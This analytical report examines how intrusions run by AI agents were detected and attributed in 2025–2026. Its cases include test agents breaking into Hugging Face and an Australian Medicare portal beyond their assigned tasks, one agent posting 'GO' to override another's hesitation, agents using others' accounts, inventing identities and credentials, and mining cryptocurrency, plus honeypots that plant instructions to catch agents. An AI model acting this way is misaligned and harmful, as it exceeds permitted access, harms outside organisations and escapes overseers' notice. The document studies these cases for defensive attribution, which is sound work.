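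In *Extending the 'Attribution Problem'*, John Sakellariadis argues that knowing who carried out an attack is not enough for deterrence, and that features of cyber operations make attribution analysis take more time and knowledge, which discourages states from relying on punishment. A government deciding whether to retaliate may also want to know what the intruder intended and what else it has access to. When the stakes are high, those answers are more urgent but not necessarily easier to find, and a mistaken retaliation does more harm.

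Lindsay's argument is therefore strongest for attacks that cause visible damage, which are also the attacks where an AI hoping to escape retaliation would most need anonymity. The argument is much weaker for an agent that quietly steals a little computing power from many victims, because none of them loses enough to justify paying for an investigation. AI could also weaken one of the links between scale and exposure. A human operation that grows tenfold needs more people, whose habits and conversations create more chances of exposure. An AI-run intrusion can grow by adding copies of an agent, possibly without adding people who could give it away. The technical evidence would still grow, because a larger attack needs more servers and computing power and touches more victims' machines.

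## How the AI break-ins of 2026 were traced

In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of outside organisations that nobody had told them to attack. These intrusions are the first real cases to compare with the human baseline. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, operated the agents in the two best-documented cases. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, noticed its intruder within days and recognised it as an AI, but did not know whose it was. Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare public health insurance scheme, learned from an email that an agent had broken into one of its websites 84 days earlier.

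### An AI intruder of unknown origin

The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. The company's monitoring system, which uses language models to separate real warnings from daily noise, flagged the break-in by connecting several signals. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, dates the detection to earlier the same week. The intrusion therefore went undetected for at most five days, compared with the median of 14 days that Mandiant reported for 2025. Detection may have been faster partly because the agents were so active. Hugging Face's log of their actions contains more than 17,000 events.

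A log of that size would normally have taken days to analyse. Hugging Face gave it to its own AI agents, which reconstructed the timeline and listed the affected credentials in hours. The company first tried commercial models, but they refused to process the attack commands because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run on their own machines). Investigators without such a model ready could lose time to safeguards that don't slow the intruder.

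By 16 July, Hugging Face had announced that an autonomous agent system had driven the intrusion from start to finish, through thousands of actions spread over short-lived machines, and that the system seemed to be built on software for security research. Hugging Face didn't know which model was involved, but said it could have been a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an open-weight model without any.

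Both possibilities imply an attacker who had decided to break in. In fact, a developer was testing its own models with their safeguards reduced, an explanation Hugging Face didn't consider in its statement. This is Heuer's problem of the unlisted hypothesis. It is hard to blame the company, because there was hardly any precedent. The omission did no visible harm, since Hugging Face named no suspect and reported the case to law enforcement.

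### How OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models find and exploit security flaws. The agents' job was to attack the test's own targets, but some inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers and went there on their own initiative to get them. An investigator could have correctly concluded that someone had set an AI to hack, yet mistakenly looked for someone with a grudge against Hugging Face.

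OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the break-in on 17 July, as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. That date comes from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in its own research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the test within six hours, but they still saw no connection with Hugging Face.

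The two companies found the connection the next day, when they compared evidence. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in someone else's account at an outside company. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them because of its own break-in. Hugging Face said its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

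The matches varied in strength. Stolen credentials can pass from one attacker to another, and OpenAI treats that match as showing only that the two companies might have been investigating the same incident. The shared account was better evidence because both investigations had reached it independently. The server name in Hugging Face's evidence pointed to OpenAI, whether or not anyone at Hugging Face had recognised it before 20 July. Someone could have planted the name to frame OpenAI, but OpenAI's records showed what its agents had been doing. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the agents to OpenAI without help, though probably not within four days of its announcement.

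Luck also played a part. The activity that set off the alert on 19 July was aimed at OpenAI's own network and had not contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone after 13 July, they would not have set off that alert, and OpenAI might have gone on thinking of itself as a customer of the victim until someone asked about the server name.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using internet access it was not supposed to have. On 27 June, an alert led responders to ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator rights on an internal server. They took the server offline, but OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, four days before the main intrusion at Hugging Face began. The people in charge of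 the response did not know that agents had been leaving one another messages on that server, or did not see why it mattered. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. A developer can quickly identify an agent from its own records, but only after something gives staff a reason to check them.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible, ten days after the intrusion began and one day after OpenAI had made the connection. The quickest formal accusation among the six human-run attacks in the previous section, over Viasat, took 75 days. But the two are hard to compare, because OpenAI was confessing. It had no secret sources to protect, no allies to consult, and no need to prove its case against someone who would deny it.

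The announcement also stated that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the activity in OpenAI's own network, which the company noticed three days after Hugging Face had gone public. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, which cites people familiar with the investigation, OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had learned of it. US law enforcement may therefore have known about an AI-run intrusion for several days without knowing whose AI it was. It is unclear how important the FBI considered this. The bureau declined to comment for *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), which noted that the date of any report to the FBI was also unknown.

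The attribution in OpenAI's confession has held up well. Hugging Face had found the server name, the outside account and the stolen credentials in its own investigation. OpenAI also brought in CrowdStrike to check its main findings, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate report on the models' behaviour. Scepticism was still reasonable in July. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised it because a story about a model that can hack a well-known company also advertises the model.

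### Innocent owners and an order that no person gave

Without OpenAI's help, investigators might well have started with the wrong people. OpenAI found that the agents used four accounts belonging to others on four services, including one as a relay and another to hold data. They also launched part of the attack from an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the public. Forlini reports that Hugging Face later amended its description of the attack to clarify that nobody had compromised Modal's infrastructure. The owners of the accounts and the application were in the same position as Karen in Lin's example. The Modal customer, though innocent, would have looked much more suspicious than Karen because it was running security-testing software.

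The agents' messages to one another would have been even more misleading. Undirected agents working together can leave orders for an intelligence agency to intercept, though this seemed unlikely in the first section, which considered an agent working alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but hesitated, reasoning that its instructions did not cover real outside infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on their shared message board and set a six-minute deadline.

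An investigator who intercepted that exchange would have seen an instruction, a deadline and a subordinate with misgivings. In a human operation, those would be strong evidence of a chain of command, but here the agent giving the instruction had no more authority than the one receiving it. Elsewhere on the board, agents divided up the work and asked each other to hold off while they prepared the next step. The messages read much like those of a human team, so an investigator would have to trace the accounts or machines behind them to find out whether a person was involved.

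Other OpenAI agents had already used Hugging Face less conspicuously in May. On 13 May, according to OpenAI, an agent used a Hugging Face user's leaked login to look for a missing file. On 26 May, other agents found six such logins and used them to create a repository. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July intrusion. The first incident came 64 days before Hugging Face's announcement, which mentions neither. As Lindsay's argument about low-value targets suggests, hardly anyone would pay to investigate a leaked login that somebody tries once, because it does so little damage.

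### The Medicare website

The Australian case was more like those small intrusions than the one in July, and it closely resembles the first section's invented case of the shipping firm's research agent. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which reconstructs the case from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that an internal OpenAI agent was assigned to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service at about four or five in the morning of 19 June in Canberra (18 June Universal Time). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files.

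OpenAI did not notice the Medicare intrusion when it happened. After the Hugging Face incident, the company reviewed billions of earlier training and evaluation runs, and by 12 August, 55 days after the intrusion, its security team had recorded it. OpenAI told the Australians 29 days later. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that this had been the wrong decision.

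The agency seems to have noticed nothing before OpenAI's email arrived. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Kwon agreed when a questioner suggested that the breach "might not have been discovered" without it. Kwon had an interest in making the email look useful, but the agency's behaviour also suggests that it didn't know. Its cybersecurity staff spent 14 and 15 September checking whether the flaw that OpenAI described was real, and they probably wouldn't have needed to start there if they had already been investigating a break-in. There was also little to notice. OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had read patient records, deleted data or arranged to come back, so the agency had only one early morning to catch it while it was active.

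The email made attribution almost unnecessary, since it identified the intruder, described the flaw and offered supporting evidence. The response was still slow. OpenAI sent the message on 10 September to a public tip-off inbox that staff checked once a day, and they opened it about 36 hours later. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the *Guardian*'s reporting, states that the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, on 15 September and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. The government knew who was responsible but took about two weeks to react publicly, because the warning had come through an ordinary channel and looked like an ordinary bug report.

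Waiting also put evidence at risk. An agency that kept its logs for the usual 90 days would have deleted its record of the June access a day or two after Services Australia confirmed the flaw. After that, the only account of what the agent had done would have been OpenAI's, with no agency logs to check it against.

The Australian government announced the breach on 24 September, 98 days after the access. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Anthony Albanese was angry about the delay. The government had less control over the timing than the Dutch had in the OPCW case. According to Information Age, the tabled messages show that staff worried OpenAI might publish before the government was ready. When the party responsible for an intrusion is also the source of the attribution, it can decide when the victim finds out and possibly when the public does.

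On the day of the announcement, Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three government systems besides the Medicare website might be affected. By 6 October, according to Information Age, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. It had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. To find such incidents, it was searching about 50 petabytes of records with some 7,000 specialised processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Few operators could afford such a search or would have kept so many records.

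### Anthropic, Meta, Google and a gym

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had similar incidents. PBS reported three in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, covers four. In each, the company was testing a model's hacking skills and had told the model that the environment was simulated, but a configuration error had connected the test to the real internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that they were dealing with real systems.

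Looking for someone with a motive would not help a victim trace one of these intrusions, because the model had mistaken the victim for part of an exercise. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, as one would expect if the model believed no real investigator would look. That finding doesn't cover a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in August.

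Two other large developers have confirmed break-ins during tests. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company, and the *Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. PBS also mentions an agent that created fake identities to try to trick people into installing malicious code. Even if an agent invents a person only to make its task easier, an investigator who starts from the false name will be looking for someone who doesn't exist.

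The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* describes a case involving a private user, an Australian named Andrew, whose agent exploited a flaw in his gym's booking system. Tracing the incident was easy because Andrew then had the agent disclose the flaw to the gym's software provider. If he had kept quiet, probably nobody would have called in forensic specialists over a lost place in a gym class.

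### Alibaba's training agent

Developers can also fail to recognise their own agents. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes how a firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from their training servers, some of it resembling cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first treated it as an ordinary security incident, perhaps a misconfigured network or a break-in from outside. But the alerts recurred at irregular times over several training runs. When the researchers compared the alert times with their training records, they found that the traffic coincided with an agent in training using its tools and running code. The agent had been diverting computing power to mining, which its task did not require.

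This case only loosely belongs in this group, because the agent misused Alibaba's own machines rather than breaking into someone else's. It is still the clearest example of investigators starting with the wrong suspect. They first considered an outside attacker, even though Alibaba owned the servers and the agent and had the records of both. An outsider with only the network traffic could have seen that an Alibaba server was mining cryptocurrency, and would probably have blamed a criminal who had broken in or an employee abusing the equipment. Alibaba traced the mining to the agent using training records that only it had.

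### Why a hostile agent might be harder to trace

Developers' records were decisive in nearly all of these cases, partly because large companies were running the agents and had stored what they did, often including their written reasoning. Someone running an open-weight model on rented machines might keep no records, or might delete them on learning what the agent had done. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. If one of those had broken into Hugging Face, the investigators would have had the victim's logs, the innocent owners' accounts and perhaps a server name nobody recognized.

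The developers also chose to come forward. In a Fortune (2026) report on another case, in which OpenAI's agents used a German wiki, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, points out that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover such events. Australia is considering mandatory reporting, and OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome it. Until reporting is mandatory, the known cases will mostly be those that a developer looked for, found and was willing to admit. They don't show how many intrusions operators have found and kept quiet about, or never found.

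The agents were pursuing tasks that did not include staying anonymous. They wrote to one another in readable English on an OpenAI server. They also used one outside account to stage attacks on both OpenAI and Hugging Face, and that account became one of the links between the two investigations. The GRU officers in the 2018 indictment made much the same mistake with their shared mailbox, even though they were trying to hide. The agents had no particular reason to be careful, so their behavior is poor evidence of how an agent would act if it were trying to avoid identification.

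Some of what the agents did would have hindered investigators anyway. They worked through other people's accounts and through machines that soon disappeared, and Hugging Face had to separate the real damage from decoy activity. An agent can therefore be hard to trace without intending to be, because the route that works may be an indirect one. But a campaign to stay anonymous would have to keep this up for months, using separate accounts for every purpose and leaving no interesting files where others could find them. None of the agents in these cases attempted that.

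### The cases compared

The times in the table run from the start of each intrusion, or from 11 July for Hugging Face.

| Case | What the victim noticed | Whom it suspected | How the source came to light | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Linked warning signs, within five days | An attacker using an AI agent, model unknown | OpenAI and Hugging Face matched credentials, a server name and an outside account | 9 days to the private link; 10 to OpenAI's public statement |
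| Medicare website, June 2026 | Apparently nothing | Nobody | OpenAI searched its old records and sent an email | 55 days until OpenAI knew; 84 to the email; 98 to the public announcement |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Unclear | Unclear | Anthropic disclosed them | Unclear; disclosures from 30 July to 9 September 2026 |
| Meta's and Google's tests | Unclear | Unclear | The developers confirmed them | Unclear; press reports in August and September 2026 |
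| Alibaba's training agent | Firewall alerts on its own servers | A misconfigured network or an outside intruder | Researchers matched alert times with training records | Several training runs |

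## Whether forensic evidence can show that a machine ran the attack

Hugging Face recognised within days that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not learn from its logs that nobody had ordered the break-in. An investigator who concludes that a machine ran an attack may mean that software automated it, that an AI agent chose the steps, or that no person directed the agent, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

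Automation alone is not evidence of AI. The WannaCry worm spread without anyone choosing individual victims, but its developers had decided in advance everything it could do. An AI agent chooses its own steps, but it may still be working for a criminal who told it to attack and then left it unsupervised. Any such order would have been given before the intrusion, usually on a computer the victim has never seen.

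| Finding | Evidence on the victim's machines | Evidence on the operator's side |
|---|---|---|
| Software automated the attack | Speed, repetition, many actions at once | The programs themselves |
| An AI agent chose the steps | Sensible changes of approach after unexpected results; replies to text that only a language model would act on | Records of the model's reasoning and of the commands it issued |
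| No person directed the agent | Almost none | The agent's full instructions, with no order to attack among them |

Investigators can show that a person gave an order by finding it, but they can show that nobody did only if their records are so complete that an order would have appeared in them.

### Speed and parallel activity

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent, and spent ten days investigating. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company calls GTG-1002 used Claude against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a few of them. Anthropic has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

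GTG-1002 was an AI-run intrusion ordered by people. They chose the targets, built the software that ran the attacks and deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude then surveyed the targets' systems, found and exploited flaws, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. The percentage depends on what counts as work, because six decisions are a tiny share of thousands of requests but may have determined the campaign's course.

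At the peak of the attack, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, a rate Anthropic considers impossible for human hackers to match. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected the error a day later. Even the corrected rate rules out a person typing each command, but it doesn't rule out an ordinary script. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, found that their test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, and so did most of the conventional bots that attacked their servers.

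Speed is better evidence of an AI agent when it comes with judgement, for example when an intruder meets an unfamiliar error and tries something suitable a moment later. In *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (Information Age, 2026), Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee says that agents now explore several routes, troubleshoot errors and reach their objectives in seconds or minutes. But a programmer can also write a script that handles common errors, and a person can have an AI assistant suggest the next command. An investigator would need to see several suitable responses to situations that nobody was likely to have planned for.

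Reports of one fast campaign show how easily using AI to build exploits can be confused with using it to run an attack. In August 2026, attackers exploited flaws in print-management software from the Australian company PaperCut and hit hundreds of organisations. From one foothold, they gained control of the victim's whole network within minutes. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that the attackers are believed to have used language models to build their exploits. Information Age goes further, describing models that tested vulnerabilities, compiled lists of targets and helped conduct the hacking. Under Riley's account, people or scripts could have run the attack, and its speed alone can't show which account is right.

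### The dispute over Anthropic's evidence

Security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing little that outsiders could check. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that the report had no indicators of compromise and described off-the-shelf techniques, according to CyberScoop. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who also complained about the missing indicators. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs.

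*An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that other organisations can use indicators to work out whether the same campaign hit them. Indicators would have helped to confirm that the campaign took place, but not that an AI ran it. If the tools were off the shelf, they would have left much the same traces when used by a human attacker. Logs of the instructions to Claude and of its actions would have allowed a real test of the 80–90% figure.

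Anthropic could see the requests sent to Claude, so it was well placed to know what the model had done. It also had an interest in presenting Claude as powerful, although admitting that spies had used it was unflattering. Its central claim was plausible, but in November 2025 readers had to take it largely on trust. Cases from 2026 in which outsiders recovered an agent's records make it easier to believe that agents can do such work, but they do not confirm how much Claude did in this campaign.

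### Remains of agent software

One of the fullest public records of a hostile agent at work exists because the agent exposed its own files by mistake. Unit 42, the threat intelligence team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published its analysis of the campaign on 30 July 2026. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), a summary from a university security centre, explains that the agent had started a file server in its own home directory, which exposed the whole operation. The agent ran on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and an open-source program called Hermes Agent. Its Chinese-speaking operator sent it one instruction over the messaging service Telegram. The agent then compared products by how widely organisations used them, gave up on an unpromising target and chose another.

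That log supports a firm answer on each point for the agent's own attempts. Software automated them, the agent chose the steps and even the targets, and a person had set it to attack. But the agent tried more than 460 targets and broke into none of them. The operator compromised all three confirmed victims by hand, through a flaw in a Citrix networking product. If one of those victims had traced its intruder to the exposed server and found the agent there, it would naturally have wrongly blamed the AI. The operator had also set up Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, but had attacked nobody with either. Finding agent software shows only that an operator had it available. To show what the agent did, investigators need a record of commands that matches the victim's logs.

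Google's evidence for "exploit_agent" also came from an exposed server. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes autonomous systems made up of several agents. Markovic's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that exploit_agent was connected to several language models, some running locally. It compared the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, inferred which flaw the update had fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it. The server also held stolen data. Two months earlier, Google had said it had not seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets.

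The server is strong evidence that somebody had built an automated system and connected it to AI models, and the stolen data shows that somebody had broken in somewhere. Investigators need logs of the system's actions to show that it carried out the break-in, because a person could have run the scripts on the server for guessing passwords and taking control of websites. Google's analysts concluded that attackers had automated both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time".

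Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google's analysts believe no human took part in any stage of the intrusion. Vanderlee's description to Information Age is narrower and covers finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to get in. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face in July with nobody steering them, so Google's "first" makes sense only if it refers to attacks that people intended. The system may have needed no one at the keyboard, but somebody still directed it, having set up exploit_agent, supplied the access keys for its models and apparently taken an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites.

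Sometimes the victim's own systems contain the agent software. CyberInsider describes an intrusion from the second quarter of 2026 in which an attacker compromised an organisation's cloud systems and combined a coding chatbot, a prompt and prepared instructions for agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours. Investigators can learn far more from such files than from network traffic, but the files can also lead them to blame the machine's owner wrongly. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that attackers have hijacked exposed AI servers and run agents from them against other organisations without the owners' knowledge.

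Many attackers and legitimate security testers also use the same agent software. The FBI warned on 13 November 2026 that attackers had been using one such testing tool, ARTEX, since at least August. *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) counts 154 open-source programs for running offensive agents. Attackers from 26 groups have used 14 of them in real operations. Some attackers give an agent only single steps of an intrusion, so finding one of these programs doesn't show that an agent chose the other steps.

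### Code, comments and invented credentials

Code written by a language model often looks recognisable because it includes tidy explanations that a hurried criminal would be unlikely to add. In May 2026, Google announced that it had found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* adds that the company may have prevented a planned mass attack by finding the exploit first. In that case, AI may have helped write an exploit that no human or machine had yet used on a large scale.

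Proof that AI wrote an exploit doesn't show who or what launched it. A person or a simple script can run AI-written code, and defenders also use AI to write exploits. Researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day of the PaperCut disclosure. Two flaws in the programming language PHP were fixed on 21 October 2026, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most of them didn't work and were probably AI-generated. An organisation that found one of them in its logs would learn very little about its attacker.

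Comments in the code have also become harder to interpret. Google found Russian comments in exploit_agent's configuration file, including an instruction for the user to enter the access keys "right here, not in the chat". That sounds like a coding assistant's advice to its user. If an assistant wrote it, the wording is the model's, and it may be in Russian because the conversation was. A person could equally have written it for a colleague. Information Age treats the comments as suggesting that a Russian speaker developed or operated the system, and they can't support much more than that.

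Volunteers have searched the open web for AI agents by their writing style. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (September 2026) described one group, Swarmchasers, whose members looked for the odd names that agents gave themselves and the phrases they reused. They reported likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a school chemistry class. Most finds were a handful of posts, and many had not been independently confirmed. A person can repeat a phrase after reading it, and a simple bot can post it over and over, so a match doesn't prove that an agent wrote the post, though it is a reason to investigate further.

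Victims would struggle to use invented credentials as evidence that an AI ran the attack. Anthropic found that Claude occasionally made up login details in the GTG-1002 campaign, or claimed to have extracted secrets that were in fact public. But a victim sees a made-up password only as a failed login. Password-guessing programs produce many failed logins, and a person working from an old list of stolen passwords produces them too. Investigators can identify the invention by comparing the agent's report to its operator with what it actually obtained, which Anthropic could do but the thirty or so targets couldn't.

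The security company Acronis found other odd errors when it examined the infrastructure of a lone operator in Taiwan. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes twelve agents that targeted hundreds of organisations in eleven countries. The agents made things up, drifted from their assignments and sent the operator more information than he could handle. Under orders not to bother him, they also passed over a Honduran military base because they judged it out of scope. A human attacker might well have chosen differently, but the base's logs could hardly have shown why the attacker passed it over.

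### Text that only a language model would act on

Some researchers set traps for AI agents using honeypots, which are decoy computers left open to attack so that their owners can study the attackers. Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, adapted an existing honeypot that imitates a server for remote logins. They placed instructions addressed to language models in the login message, in files and in the output of common commands. A conventional bot would ignore the instructions, and a person would probably see them as a trick, but an agent that reads everything on the screen might obey them.

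An attacker that followed the planted instructions counted as a potential AI agent. If it also responded about as fast as the test agents, which typically took 1.7 seconds, it counted as a confirmed one. The researchers needed both signs because following the instructions helps to rule out conventional bots, and the response time helps to rule out people. They ran the honeypot on ten internet addresses in several countries and advertised it with tempting domain names.

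In about three months, Reworr and Volkov's honeypot recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight potential AI agents. One obeyed the honeypot's instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov think this was probably a person who happened to comply, though it could have been a slow agent. It could also have been someone who pasted the server's output into a chatbot and typed whatever it suggested. In that case, a language model would have responded to the bait while a person carried out the attack.

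Palisade Research's public dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, lists 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones in its latest counts, which run into December 2025. The 14 detections came from only seven internet addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 separate attackers. The dashboard recorded roughly one potential agent per million interactions in the first three months and slightly fewer over the whole period.

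Those figures don't establish that only one attack in a million involves AI, because a bot may account for thousands of interactions while a careful agent may need only a few. The honeypot also missed every agent that ignored the bait, and it covered only remote-login servers, where simple bots dominate. Reworr and Volkov acknowledge that attackers who go after better-protected systems may behave differently. The counts stop before 2026, when reports of AI-run intrusions became common. A positive result from the honeypot is therefore much more informative than a negative one.

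### What the graded reports can support

Daniel Miessler's dataset *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) gives a rough idea of how good the published evidence is. On 17 November 2026 it listed 289 reported attacks since January 2023 in which someone had stated or credibly suspected the use of AI. It has three grades of evidence.

| Grade | What it requires | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A statement by the model provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator, with evidence such as recovered prompts or provider records | 146 |
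| Strong | A credible security company or agency infers the use of AI from traces such as AI-written code | 110 |
| Suspected | Plausible but thin, second-hand or based on the attacker's own claim | 33 |

Just over half of the cases have the highest grade, but the grade applies only to whether attackers used AI at all. For example, a faked video call that deceived the engineering company Arup in January 2024 counts as confirmed, although the AI was assisting a human fraudster. A separate label records how much of the attack the AI ran. By that measure, AI assisted a person in 197 cases, worked semi-autonomously in 67 and ran the attack on its own in 25. A person may still have ordered the attacks in that last group.

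In none of the 27 cases from 2024 did the AI do at least a good part of the attack work, compared with 13 of the 80 from 2025 and 79 of the 177 from 2026. Some of that rise must be real, since agents became far more capable over the period. But investigators were also looking harder for AI, and security companies had more reason to publish what they found. Because the dataset counts reports, it can't separate these causes or show how many AI-run intrusions investigators attributed to people.

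Outsiders could check few of the cases. Two or more independent publishers had reported 57 of them, only one publisher had reported another 201, and the other 31 were known only through incident databases. A model provider's statement about its own records can earn the top grade even if nobody else has seen those records, which was the critics' complaint about GTG-1002. The dataset is useful for finding cases and seeing what kind of evidence each one has. It is less suitable for estimating the likelihood that an agent ran a newly discovered intrusion, and the figures give no estimate for undirected agents.

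### What the agent's own computer preserves

Investigators can learn far more if they get hold of the computer the agent ran on. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands, send emails and control a web browser. They installed it on a virtual machine, gave it a series of tasks and copied the disk after each one. By comparing successive copies, they worked out which files each action had created or changed.

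The transcripts of the agent's sessions were the most informative source. They contained timestamped records of the user's messages, the agent's replies, and each command it issued with the result. Other files showed which model the agent used, what it was permitted to do, what it had stored in its memory and which tasks it had scheduled for itself. Some deleted conversations remained on the disk under another name. Investigators can often use these records to trace a command back through the model's stated reasoning to a person's request.

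Gruber and Hilgert propose four labels for an agent's actions: directly instructed by the user, derived from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent, or indeterminate. The hard cases are those that could fit either the second or the third label. In the Medicare case, one investigator might say that OpenAI's agent interpreted its research assignment too broadly, and another that it came up with the break-in by itself. Both would agree that no person told it to attack, so the full instruction matters more for attribution than the label does.

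The transcripts can also contain orders that seem to come from a human but don't. OpenClaw's agent can delegate work to temporary assistants, and their transcripts label the main agent's instructions "user". An investigator who found only an assistant's transcript might mistake the main agent for a person. Investigators would have to trace the delegation back to the first conversation, much as they would have had to trace the "GO" message that one OpenAI agent posted for another.

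Even a complete disk may not show why an agent acted. Many model providers release only a summary of a model's reasoning, and models' explanations often omit what influenced their output. OpenClaw doesn't store the exact text the model received before each decision. Rerunning the agent may not help, because the same request can produce different actions. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of things to check periodically. If an investigator reran an agent and saw no break-in, that wouldn't show that the original agent needed an order to attempt one.

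The experiment was also easier than a real investigation. Gruber and Hilgert studied a single version of a cooperative assistant on one operating system, and they already knew which tasks they had given it. Investigators of a real attack may have an incomplete disk, or one used by a different kind of agent. The work can be slow even with good access. Three researchers spent six days in total at OpenAI trying to understand the agents that had broken into Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

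A victim normally has none of these records. It can see the requests that reached its systems, the commands that ran there and any files left behind. Those may be enough to conclude that an agent probably chose the steps, but they don't include the conversation that would show whether someone told it to attack. An agent that a criminal told to steal medical records could send a server the same requests as an agent looking for a statistic for a report.

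### Which signs will last

Several of these signs depend on weaknesses that developers are trying to remove. Better models should invent fewer credentials and make fewer strange mistakes. Developers also train models to ignore instructions planted in what they read, because criminals use such instructions against ordinary users, so traps like Palisade's will catch fewer of them. Google's analysts found that current attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", which makes them noisy and easier to catch, but Markovic reports that the analysts expect more stealth as the tools and models improve.

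Other signs will lose value because people are adopting the same tools. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told ITPro that all threat actors had probably benefited from AI in some way (*We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*). If nearly every attacker uses AI to write code, AI-written code no longer helps distinguish an agent from a person. Speed will also stop being a useful sign as more people hand the fast parts of their attacks to AI.

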